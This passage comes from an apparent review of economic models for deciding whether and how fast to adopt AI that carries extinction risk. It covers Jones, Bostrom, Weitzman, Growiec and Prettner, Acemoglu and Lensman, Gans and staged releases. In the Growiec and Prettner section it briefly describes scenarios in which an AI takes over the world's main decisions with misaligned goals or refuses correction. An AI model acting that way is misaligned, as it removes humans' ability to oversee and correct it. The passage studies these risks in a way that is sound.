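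Few people feel that way about their own lives or their parents'. Jones's planner values longer lives highly only because births do not adjust when people live longer. Someone who thinks death is bad for the person who dies needs a different reason to value longer lives.

### Who counts

One such reason is to count only the people alive today. Their expected welfare follows from the same formula with b set to zero, because a person who discounts at ρ and dies at rate m puts a weight on the future that falls at ρ + m. Jones's main calibration fixes only ρ − b, at 1 percent, so it also applies to people alive now who discount at 1 percent and ignore everyone not yet born. The 29 percent cutoff therefore does not depend on counting future people, but the 91 percent cutoff does. With b and ρ both zero, r is 1 percent without the AI and 0.5 percent with it, and the cutoff with 10 percent growth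 is 52 percent.

The table applies Jones's formula to four views of who counts and how births respond. In every row γ is 2, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent and mortality halves. The birth rate without AI is 1 percent, which keeps the population steady.

| Who counts, and what happens to births | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone; birth rate unchanged | 29% | any risk below 100% |
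| Everyone; same number of births each year | 21% | 46% |
| Everyone; births fall to keep the population steady | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Only people alive now | 22% | 48% |

For a patient planner, the acceptable risk ranges from half a percent to just under 100 percent, even though the technology is the same in every row. Disagreement about population makes a larger difference here than disagreement about γ, so we can't tell whether someone wants the AI just from knowing that they care about the long-term future.

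Maximizing average welfare gives much the same answer as assuming a steady population. Growiec and Prettner distinguish a planner who maximizes the total welfare of everyone alive at each date from one who maximizes the average. The second planner gains nothing from a larger population, so the cutoff stays at 4.9 percent. Growiec and Prettner also allow for positions in between by raising population to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half and a discount rate of 2 percent, the cutoff is 17 percent. Both extremes have well-known problems. Maximizing the total can favor an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI told to maximize the average might keep the population small by any means, including killing.

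Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the view that counts only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as

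(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which means x can be as high as 97 percent. Bostrom's general formula for the cutoff is

1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent figure comes from weighting a year of life in the distant future as heavily as next year. Someone who discounts at 3 percent a year would accept only a 44 percent risk for the same 1,400 years. Both figures also come from comparing launching now with never launching. Ord points out that a person dying of thirst might reasonably pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a shop nearby sells one for a dollar. Similarly, a planner can accept a high cutoff and still want to wait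 if a few more years of work would make the AI much safer. Bostrom analyzes that choice later.

Jones's calibration overstates how long people alive now will live. Its annual death rate of 1 percent gives them another 100 years on average, compared with Bostrom's figure of 40. A rate of 2.5 percent fits better, and halving it raises the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth from 29 to 40 percent.

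Old and young people would disagree for the same reason. If AI halved everyone's death rate and everyone discounted the future at 1 percent, then, leaving consumption aside, somebody with a 10 percent annual chance of dying would accept up to a 45 percent risk of immediate death. Somebody with a 0.5 percent chance would accept only up to 17 percent, because most of the years that person stands to gain are decades away. This disagreement by age would add to the one between rich and poor in Jones's simple model.

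Counting only existing people, however, gives no weight to children who will be born next year. It also implies that if a technology gave everyone alive 1,400 good years and then ended humanity, the missing generations would be no loss. Bostrom does not treat this view as complete. He leaves the interests of possible future people to later work, and notes that his earlier research found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely.

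### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Jones grants that many people would not equate a 10 percent chance of extinction with the certain death of a tenth of the population. If they are right, every cutoff above is too high.

The equivalence depends partly on the fixed birth rate. In Jones's model, a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever. If later births would instead replace the people lost, extinction is worse, because it also prevents those births. Suppose the population is steady, 1 percent of people die each year, and the planner discounts at 1 percent. For each person alive, extinction then eliminates the equivalent of 100 years of utility, 50 for that person and 50 for successors. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the loss is 1,000 years, 909 of them for successors.

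Growiec and Prettner accept that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than extinction, because their children can outlive them only in the first case. They suggest that a planner could account for this extra aversion by using a higher discount rate. For a one-time gamble, that would usually have the opposite effect. In Jones's model without mortality gains, a higher discount rate raises the cutoff, so the planner becomes more willing to gamble with extinction.

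Surveys give only limited support to the idea that extinction is uniquely bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone but from which humanity recovers. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), about 69 percent of the Americans in one study and 70 percent of the Chinese in another said that extinction within 100 years would be bad. Around a quarter of the Americans called it neither good nor bad. These answers suggest that many people put little weight on the lost future, which is closer to Jones's treatment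 than the objection implies. However, the surveys only measure opinion, and a majority could be wrong about how bad extinction would be.

Another dispute is over whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects or by how things finally turn out. Judged by prospects, Jones's two cases are equally bad. *Assessing risky social situations* gives an example in which this way of judging goes wrong. In the example, climate change will either help the far north and south and hurt the tropics, or do the reverse. Each person might gain or lose, so nobody's prospects need be worse, yet the final distribution of welfare is certain to be much worse than before. A planner who judges by final outcomes and dislikes inequality could still prefer the extinction gamble to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

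A planner who does think extinction is worse can add a separate loss, K, to cover whatever the sum of individual lives leaves out, such as the end of human culture. The cutoff becomes

δ\* = [U(with) − U(without)] / [U(with) + K].

If K is as large as the entire value of the future without AI, extinction becomes roughly twice as bad. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, this lowers the cutoff from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. If mortality also halves, this K lowers the cutoff from 29 to 17 percent, which is still several times the risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption without longer lives.

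## What if nobody knows how large the risk is?

So far we have assumed that the planner knows δ, as a gambler knows the odds at roulette, but nobody knows δ for AI. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman distinguishes risk, where the odds are known and only the outcome is random, from uncertainty, where people must also estimate the odds from limited evidence. An expected-utility planner deals with uncertainty by averaging over the possible values of δ, weighting each by its plausibility. The effect of averaging depends on whether the danger comes once or every year.

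### A one-time risk

In the model with a single gamble, expected welfare is (1 − δ) times the welfare of a world that survives with AI. This product is linear in the risk δ, as Markus' Academy notes, so only the planner's average estimate of δ affects the choice. A planner who thinks δ is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent acts as if it were 5 percent. With γ = 2 and growth rising to 10 percent, the cutoff is 4.9 percent, so this planner narrowly rejects the gamble.

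The spread of the estimates does affect whether to investigate first. If δ were known to be 5 percent, there would be nothing to find out. When the estimates differ, a planner who could learn which one is correct would use the AI if it was safe and refuse it otherwise. That would raise expected welfare by 2.6 percent, a third of what infinite consumption with no risk would add.

### A yearly hazard

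When the danger recurs every year, survival is itself evidence. A high hazard would probably have killed everyone sooner, so each year people survive makes a low hazard more likely. The hazard the planner should use after T years is

h(T) = E[δ·e^(−δT)] / E[e^(−δT)],

where E means the average over the possible values of δ. It starts at the plain average and falls towards the lowest possible value.

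Jones treats δ as a fixed number, but his simple model extends easily to an uncertain δ. Suppose utility is logarithmic, growth is 10 percent, and δ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent.

1. At the start, the average hazard is 1.5 percent. A year of use costs 0.015 × 6 = 0.09 in expected utility and adds about 0.10, so the planner begins.
2. After T years, the hazard is 1 percent plus 1 percent times e^(−0.01T)/(1 + e^(−0.01T)).
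3. The planner stops when h(T)·(6 + 0.1T) = 0.1, which happens after about 7.5 years, with the hazard at 1.48 percent.
4. The chance of surviving is the average of e^(−0.075) and e^(−0.15), or 89 percent, so the total risk is about 11 percent.

A planner who knew that δ was 1 percent would run the AI for 40 years, and one who knew it was 2 percent would never start. The uncertain planner runs it for 7.5 years, which is too short if δ is 1 percent and too long if it is 2 percent.

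The planner learns very little from surviving in this example. After ten years, the probability that the lower hazard is the true one has risen only from 50 to 52.5 percent, and it would take 220 years to reach 90 percent. A planner who ignored this evidence and assumed a hazard of 1.5 percent throughout would stop ten months earlier.

The evidence matters more when the possible hazards are far apart. If δ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 percent, the average is 2.55 percent, too high for the first year of use to be worthwhile on its own. Yet with log utility, running the AI for a century gives an expected utility of 7.3, compared with 6 for never starting, despite a 54 percent chance of extinction. This is because if people survive the early years, the technology is probably safe and can make them enormously rich. With γ = 2, being enormously rich is worth little more than being rich, so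 the planner chooses not to run the AI.

This reasoning assumes the hazard stays constant. If developers keep making the AI more capable, surviving ten years of weaker systems is poor evidence of how risky the next one is.

### What finding out is worth

Learning δ in advance is very valuable because the uncertain planner's choice is wrong whichever hazard is true. The table gives expected utility in the example with hazards of 1 and 2 percent.

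| What the planner does | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the AI | 6 | 6 |
| Uses it without knowing δ | 6.036 | 6.005 |
| Learns δ first, then decides | 6.352 | 6.041 |

In both columns, learning δ first makes the gain from AI more than nine times as large. The information is worth as much as a safe, permanent rise in consumption of 37 percent with log utility, or 4 percent with γ = 2. In either case, a planner who discounts at 2 percent a year would be willing to wait more than a century for it, because the only drawback of waiting in this model is that the gain comes later.

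Even imperfect information about the risk is worth a lot. With log utility, a test that identified the true hazard four times out of five would be worth 40 percent as much as knowing it for certain. The planner would run the AI for 26 years after a good result and would never run it after a bad one.

The planner has to learn how large the risk is from research, or from harms short of extinction that appear during gradual adoption, because it can't easily learn this by running the AI and counting the years of survival. Acemoglu and Lensman study learning from such harms.

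### A planner who refuses to average

Averaging requires the planner to assign a probability to each value of δ. Economists call the situation ambiguity when nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities. Some of them think a cautious planner should then prepare for the worst plausible case. In the example, that planner would treat δ as 2 percent and never start.

This rule is flawed because the planner's decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate on the list. If 99 experts thought the hazard was 1 percent and one thought it was 2 percent, the planner would still refuse. Someone must therefore decide which estimates are plausible enough to include, and that is much the same problem as choosing weights.

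*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) shows that compromise between experts is even harder when a planner who wants to combine people's beliefs and tastes worries that all of the beliefs may be wrong. If the planner adds up everyone's utility and insists on protection against such errors, the planner must adopt one person's belief rather than blend them. If one person believes δ is 1 percent and another believes it is 2 percent, adopting one person's belief leads to either 40 years of use or none, while blending the two leads to 7.5 years. The planner can avoid this problem if people have different tastes and share some beliefs, but people who disagree about AI risk may share very few of the beliefs that matter.

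### When the expected loss is infinite

Weitzman thought expected utility, properly applied, already explains why people fear unknown odds more than known ones. His argument is known as the dismal theorem.

The argument uses the standard utility function without the constant ū. Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up today to have one more certain unit in the distant future. The amount depends on how poor they might be by then, because an extra unit is worth most in the worst outcomes. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve and people know its width, very bad outcomes are so improbable that the amount is finite. If they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, they must allow for the chance that it is much larger than it seems. Averaging over the possible widths produces a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability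 of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than under a bell curve.

Suppose γ = 2, so that each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. For the total to be finite, each further halving has to be less than about a quarter as likely as the one before. On a bell curve, the probabilities eventually fall much faster than that. Suppose instead that the probability of m halvings is proportional to m^(−10). Six halvings are then 16 percent as likely as five, which is low enough, but eight are 26 percent as likely as seven, and the ratio keeps rising towards 100 percent. Beyond the seventh halving, when consumption is below 1 percent of today's, each worse outcome adds more to the total than the last, so the total is infinite.

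More data do not remove the problem, because any finite number of observations leaves some doubt about how wide the distribution is. However, the theorem holds only if people stay averse to risk however poor they become, nothing they already know rules out a very wide distribution, and consumption has no floor. Strictly, the theorem says that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite. Expected utility also falls without limit if γ is above 1, but it stays finite in the log case.

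The third condition fails in Jones's models because death has a utility of zero and extinction is the only catastrophe, so the most anyone can lose is the value of being alive. At today's consumption, a one in a million chance of extinction lowers expected utility by six millionths of a unit. Weitzman makes his model finite in the same way, with essentially the utility function that Hall and Jones used. He sets a floor on consumption, below which people die, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 years of consumption and γ is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 years, to reflect the loss of a whole civilization, the floor is 0.1 percent.

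Weitzman argues that a floor on consumption makes the expected loss finite, but the answer still depends on the level of the floor, which nobody knows. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 percent makes an extra unit of consumption about 100 times as valuable in the worst outcome. Jones's models are less sensitive, since a tenfold error in the probability of extinction changes the expected loss only tenfold. But this is because they leave out anything worse than death. With γ = 2, utility in these models falls without limit as people get poorer, so the expected loss could become infinite again if the models included catastrophes that left survivors with consumption arbitrarily close to zero.

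The climate economist William Nordhaus was the theorem's best-known critic. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but concludes that the theorem applies only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

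Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would also not help a planner choose between policies. Suppose going ahead with AI leaves some chance of unlimited disaster, and so does giving it up, perhaps because of a pandemic. Both policies then have an infinite expected loss, and the planner cannot rank them.

The part of Weitzman's argument that does carry over to extinction is that uncertainty about how widely shocks vary can raise the average probability of disaster. Suppose a disaster happens if some shock is at least four standard deviations above normal. If shocks follow a bell curve of known width, the chance is about 1 in 32,000. If the width is equally likely to be half or one and a half times as large, the average chance of crossing the same threshold is about 1 in 520, roughly 60 times higher. Only the average probability matters for a one-time gamble, and an estimate from a single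 trusted model may be far below it.

### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several possible catastrophes, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a planner cannot judge large catastrophes one at a time. In the paper's simplest example, γ is 2 and two disasters, each of which would halve consumption, are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them.

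Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption, now and at the later date, to prevent one of the two disasters. It would give up 33 percent if that disaster were the only one. The threat of the other disaster raises the figure because it makes future people poorer, which makes protecting their consumption more valuable. Society would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, rather than 80, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful.

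Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since society would give up 40 percent to prevent either disaster alone. But after paying for one, society would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35 percent cost, so it does best to prevent exactly one. With three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find a case in which it is best to prevent the second and third and accept the first, even though the first would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

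These catastrophes reduce consumption but leave people alive. Other extinction risks have a different effect. They make the planner willing to accept more risk from AI, because there is less to lose if the world may end anyway. The effect is small in Jones's single-gamble model with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, where a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes raises the acceptable AI risk only from 4.9 to 5.0 percent. If the AI would also eliminate that other risk, for instance by stopping pandemics, the cutoff rises to 9.6 percent. Growiec and Prettner agree that an AI would be more attractive if it reduced other extinction risks, but point out that it could also increase them by designing deadly pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. They also think the danger from AI is much larger than the dangers it could remove.

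### Fast growth and extinction in the same scenarios

Growiec and Prettner's paper, which *Economic Modelling* published in 2026, also replaces the single number δ with a tree of scenarios. It has four branching points, each with its own probability:

- p₁: somebody builds transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people can.
- p₂: the AI takes over the world's main decisions.
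- p₃: its goals are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it is not corrigible, meaning that it will not let anyone correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

The probability of doom, which here means extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, is

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·[p₃ + (1 − p₃)·p₄].

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they choose illustrative values that roughly reproduce well-known overall guesses. The table shows four of their sets of values and adds the chance of a takeover that goes well and the chance of doom if a takeover happens.

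| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Takeover that goes well | Doom, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 65% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% | 19% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4% | 2% | 19% |

Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Doom also requires a takeover, so a planner deciding whether to allow one should look at the last column. The planner should make the same decision in the third and fourth rows, although p(doom) is 40 times higher in the third. Someone who thinks AI will probably come to nothing has a low p(doom), but that is no reason to worry less about what happens if it succeeds.

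The same structure makes it a mistake to average growth and risk separately. Suppose utility is logarithmic and AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. Weak AI leaves growth at 2 percent and is harmless, while strong AI raises growth to 10 percent with a 40 percent chance of extinction. On average, growth is 6 percent and the risk is 20 percent. In Jones's single-gamble model, with r at 2 percent, welfare per person is 6/r + g/r², which is 350 at 2 percent growth, 450 at 6 percent and 550 at 10 percent. Using the averages gives 0.8 × 450 = 360, so the AI looks better than the 350 available without it. The correct calculation takes each scenario whole:

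½ × 350 + ½ × 0.6 × 550 = 340.

The planner should refuse. The separate averages count some fast growth in worlds that are safe, and there is none in this example.

Growiec and Prettner also model a gamble in which extinction comes later, not immediately as in the one described earlier. This might happen with an AI that cannot be corrected. Their main case again has 30 percent growth after a takeover, with γ = 1.5. Their utility scale greatly overstates the value of a year of life, so the last column shows the results recalculated with Jones's value of 6.

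| Danger after a takeover | Published limit | Limit with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 0.28% chance | 16% chance |
| Extinction after 50 years | 1.2% chance | 68% chance |
| Certain extinction at a later date | no sooner than 196 years | no sooner than 63 years |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. With a more believable value of life, however, their planner would take substantial risks, especially delayed ones, because their 3 percent discount rate makes anything 50 or more years away count for less than a quarter as much as it would today.

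Assuming that only a takeover brings fast growth also makes the gamble look better. If AI under human control could deliver 10 percent growth, a takeover would raise growth only from 10 to 30 percent. With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction would fall from 16 to 5.4 percent.

The paper also calculates that, with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With v = 6, the planner would still give up 80 percent. If the economy grows 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent of consumption delays each standard of living by only about seven years.

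When danger recurs every year, a link between growth and risk can help the planner. In the earlier example with hazards of 1 and 2 percent, suppose the more dangerous AI also brings growth of 20 percent a year instead of 10. Only the ratio of g to δ matters, and it is the same for both AIs, so the planner should stop at the same level of consumption in either case. The planner can tell when to stop by watching consumption alone, so learning δ in advance would be worth nothing.

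## Should adoption wait until society has learned about the harms?

Jones's planner decides how long to run an AI, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how much of the economy should use a new technology, and how soon. In their model, each sector of the economy, such as education, banking or health care, uses either a safe old technology or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks.

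In this model, people survive the harmful outcome, called a disaster, and some sectors can go back to the old technology. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The planner can therefore start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. The passage of time provides only information in this model, though in reality researchers might also use it to make the technology safer.

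### The adoption rule

A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and Q_N with the new one. These grow at rates g_O and g_N, with g_N higher. If a disaster happens, each sector using the new technology suffers damage of D_i·Q_N a year, where D_i is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. In the main version of the model D_i is at least 1, so after a disaster the planner wants every sector to switch back. A sector is unable to do so with probability η. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that cannot give up chatbots even after the harm to learning becomes clear.

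The planner believes with probability μ that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the chance of a disaster at any moment is μλ. Quiet years lower μ according to Bayes' rule:

μ/(1−μ) = [μ₀/(1−μ₀)] · e^(−λt),

where μ₀ is the belief at the start.

The planner is risk-neutral, which means that a unit of output always counts the same, however rich or poor people are. At a discount rate of ρ, a stream of output that starts at 1 and grows at rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g). When a disaster strikes, a sector that can switch back is therefore worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O). A sector that is stuck is worth (1 − D_i)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N), which is zero or negative. The difference between the two is the loss from being stuck, so the planner uses the new technology in a sector if

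Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D_i − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the extra output from the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The term in brackets is what the sector would then lose in every future year, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

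Writing s for Q_O/Q_N and solving for D_i gives a damage threshold:

D\* = 1 + (ρ − g_N) · [ (1 − s)/(μλη) − s/(ρ − g_O) ].

The planner uses the new technology in every sector where a disaster would do less damage than the threshold D\*. This threshold rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one (s falls) and as years without a disaster make one seem less likely (μ falls).

Any sector can switch back freely until a disaster strikes. The planner delays adoption in a sector because a disaster might strike while the sector is using the technology and leave it unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of that risk, so the planner eventually lets the sector adopt.

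### How long adoption takes

Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent and growth under the old technology at 2 percent. For the new technology they try growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 percent, based on a McKinsey forecast of what AI and other automation could add to American growth. The two technologies start out equally good. Damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the annual arrival rate, λ, is 5 percent.

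The initial probability of a disaster in the model is 20 percent. The median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts was about 10 percent, and the model doubles it to cover lesser misuses. This is a loose way to choose the number, since the model's damages don't include extinction.

With damages spread from 1 to 5, the share of sectors using the new technology is (D\* − 1)/4. This share follows the path below as long as no disaster has happened.

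| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the slower-growth case, sectors start adopting the new technology in year 18, and all of them use it by year 43. In the faster-growth case, adoption starts in year 9 and finishes in year 59. More sectors use the technology in the faster-growth case until about year 22, and fewer do from then until adoption finishes.

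The initial wait is partly due to the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it were already 20 percent better, adoption in the slower-growth case would begin in year 3 but still not finish until year 35, so the initial advantage brings forward the start of adoption much more than the end.

Learning matters far more. If society learned nothing from quiet years and μ stayed at 20 percent, the first sector would adopt in year 37 in the slower-growth case, and the share of sectors using the new technology would never pass 70 percent. In the faster-growth case, that share would never pass 10 percent. Irreversibility also delays adoption substantially. With slower growth, full adoption takes 22 years if a tenth of sectors would be unable to switch back, 43 years if half would be, and 53 years if all would be. If every sector could switch back, the planner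 would use the new technology everywhere as soon as it was even slightly better.

Adoption eventually speeds up because the threshold depends on 1/μ, which grows almost exponentially once μ is small. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption accelerates whenever the new technology's growth advantage is below a limit that rises without bound over time. Their 2023 working paper had this condition the wrong way round. The acceleration also depends on how sectors differ. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published paper, sectors differ in how productive the new technology is but not in how much damage it could do. Learning then tends to make adoption slow down over time once the belief in a disaster is low.

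### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

This example uses a sector in year 40 with damages of three times its output. In both cases, the chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps the sector is 0.08 percent. The amounts below are multiples of the new technology's output in the sector that year.

1. With 2.6 percent growth, the new technology adds 0.21 to this year's output.
2. Getting stuck would cost 39 in lost output from the old technology. It would also cost 143 in net damage, which is 2 a year multiplied by 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71.
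3. The expected loss is 0.08 percent of 182, or 0.15, so the sector should adopt.
4. With 3.8 percent growth, the new technology adds 0.51, but the multiplier is now 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500. The net damage is 1,000 and the expected loss is 0.84, so the sector should wait.

Damage grows as fast as the technology improves, so being stuck with the technology is much worse when it improves rapidly. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. If no disaster would ever occur, the planner's caution wastes about 11 percent of the technology's total value in the slower-growth case and about 3 percent in the faster one.

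Both effects are so large because growth of 3.8 percent is close to the discount rate of 4 percent. The discount rate must be higher than g_N in this model, or total welfare would be infinite. As g_N approaches the discount rate, adoption at any date falls to zero. With growth of 3.99 percent, the planner would use the technology in only 6 percent of sectors after 60 years. As with Weitzman's dismal theorem, the result depends mostly on a sum that is nearly infinite.

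A slightly higher discount rate removes the paradox. The table shows the number of years until every sector uses the new technology, with everything else unchanged.

| Discount rate | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 43 | 59 |
| 4.5% | 39 | 39 |
| 5% | 36 | 32 |
| 6% | 31 | 24 |

At a discount rate of 5 percent or more, adoption of the faster-growing technology is ahead throughout. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 4 percent to match a risk-free interest rate, but 5 percent is also reasonable. Their conclusion that adoption should be gradual is therefore much more robust than their conclusion that faster growth should slow adoption. The model also doesn't work for the 10 percent growth in Jones's examples unless the discount rate is above 10 percent.

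The paradox also reverses when damages are smaller than output. Suppose a disaster would do damage equal to half of a sector's output. The new technology would still produce a net benefit, which would overtake the old technology's output once the new technology was twice as good. That takes 116 years from the start with 2.6 percent growth but only 39 years with 3.8 percent. Faster growth shortens the period in which being stuck with the new technology is a problem, so this sector should adopt after about two years with faster growth and after eight or nine with slower growth.

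Faster growth also speeds up adoption if damages are large but do not increase as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this case in their appendix and find that adoption is then much quicker overall. They argue, however, that many feared harms from AI grow with its capabilities. Disinformation probably does, because better models write more convincing text. It is less clear for a harm such as students learning less because chatbots do their homework, since a chatbot that can already do all the homework cannot do much more damage by improving.

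### A planner who dislikes risk

Risk neutrality is a strange assumption for disasters this large. In year 40 of the slower-growth case, 78 percent of sectors would be using the new technology. If a disaster struck then, half of those sectors would be unable to switch back, and the damage would equal about 114 percent of the economy's output. The risk-neutral planner treats this like any other loss and accepts a small chance of it.

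In Jones's models γ is usually 1 or more, so utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A planner with those preferences would never let adoption go this far if the damage were subtracted from consumption. With slower growth, a disaster in year 40 would wipe out all net output if more than about 71 percent of sectors were using the technology, so the planner would have to keep adoption below that share. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion to later work and cite Jones's results as evidence that it would matter a great deal.

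### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is just as likely to arrive when nobody uses the technology as when everybody does. With slower growth, 59 percent of the disasters that would eventually happen would arrive before the first sector adopted, so society would learn of the danger without suffering any damage. They defend the assumption that use doesn't affect the odds by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems right for some harms. For example, researchers can test whether an AI model helps with cyberattacks before anyone releases it. But nobody could have learned in a laboratory how social media would affect teenagers or elections.

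Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models two periods in which society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. Using AI brings a benefit b per unit of use in each period, and with probability μ it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. The second period has weight w.

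Suppose that society can reverse its use of AI. Using it everywhere in the first period has an expected payoff of b − μd in that period. It also settles the question, so in the second period society keeps AI only if it is safe, which is worth w(1 − μ)b. The planner goes ahead if the total is positive, which means

μ < (1 + w)·b / (d + w·b).

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the draft's own payoffs imply a plus sign.) With b = 1, d = 3 and w = 0.9, the planner adopts AI if the probability of harm is below 49 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 33 percent. If the probability is between these two figures, the planner expects a loss in the first period but adopts AI anyway to learn whether it is harmful.

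Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, the kind in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Suppose tests would discover a real harm half the time, whether or not anyone uses AI. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period, with the same values of b, d and w.

| How society learns | Harm 30% likely | Harm 36% likely |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | All | None |
| From tests, use reversible | All | None |
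| From tests, use irreversible | None | None |
| From use, use reversible | All | All |
| From use, use irreversible | 59% | 44% |

When harm is 30 percent likely, the chance to learn leads the planner to delay adoption only if use is irreversible. If society learns from tests, adopting at once is worth 0.19 and waiting for the results is worth 0.36, because a planner who waits can still reject AI. If society learns from use, the planner adopts AI in just over half of the economy, which reveals most harms and limits the damage if AI proves harmful.

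If harm is 36 percent likely, a planner who cannot learn about it would reject AI. A planner who can learn from using AI has a reason to adopt some, even if adoption is irreversible. But if adoption is irreversible and harm is more than about 37.5 percent likely, the planner would not adopt AI at all.

The journal *Economic Policy* published Gans's work and summarized it in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. The summary claims that learning from real-world use removes any reason to delay adoption. This is true only when society can reverse adoption. Gans's own conclusion is more careful. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

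If learning requires use, waiting is also a problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, because it would leave μ at 20 percent. In the slower-growth case, even the safest sector would not adopt for 37 years. Using the technology early in a few low-damage sectors would be worthwhile for the information alone, as long as society could learn something from them about the other sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman name such experiments as an important topic for future work.

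### Trying it on a few people

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds the option of a limited release. A developer can give an AI system to a small group of users, see what happens, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. When the expected harm is too large for a full release, the paper's planner always tests the system on at least a few people, because the first testers provide the most information.

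Suppose a test on 10 percent of the population is certain to be informative, and the chance of learning from a smaller test rises with the square root of its size. A test on 2.5 percent then has a 50 percent chance of being informative. The planner would choose this size if the expected future benefit of the information, per member of the population, was a tenth of the expected net harm from each tester. Even a fairly harmful test can therefore be worthwhile, because few people take part and everyone benefits from the result.

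Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. In April 2026 the company gave its Claude Mythos model a limited release to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their economic model that the developer can withdraw the system and that harm is proportional to the number of users. The second assumption often fails for AI, since a few people with a tool for cyberattacks could harm millions.

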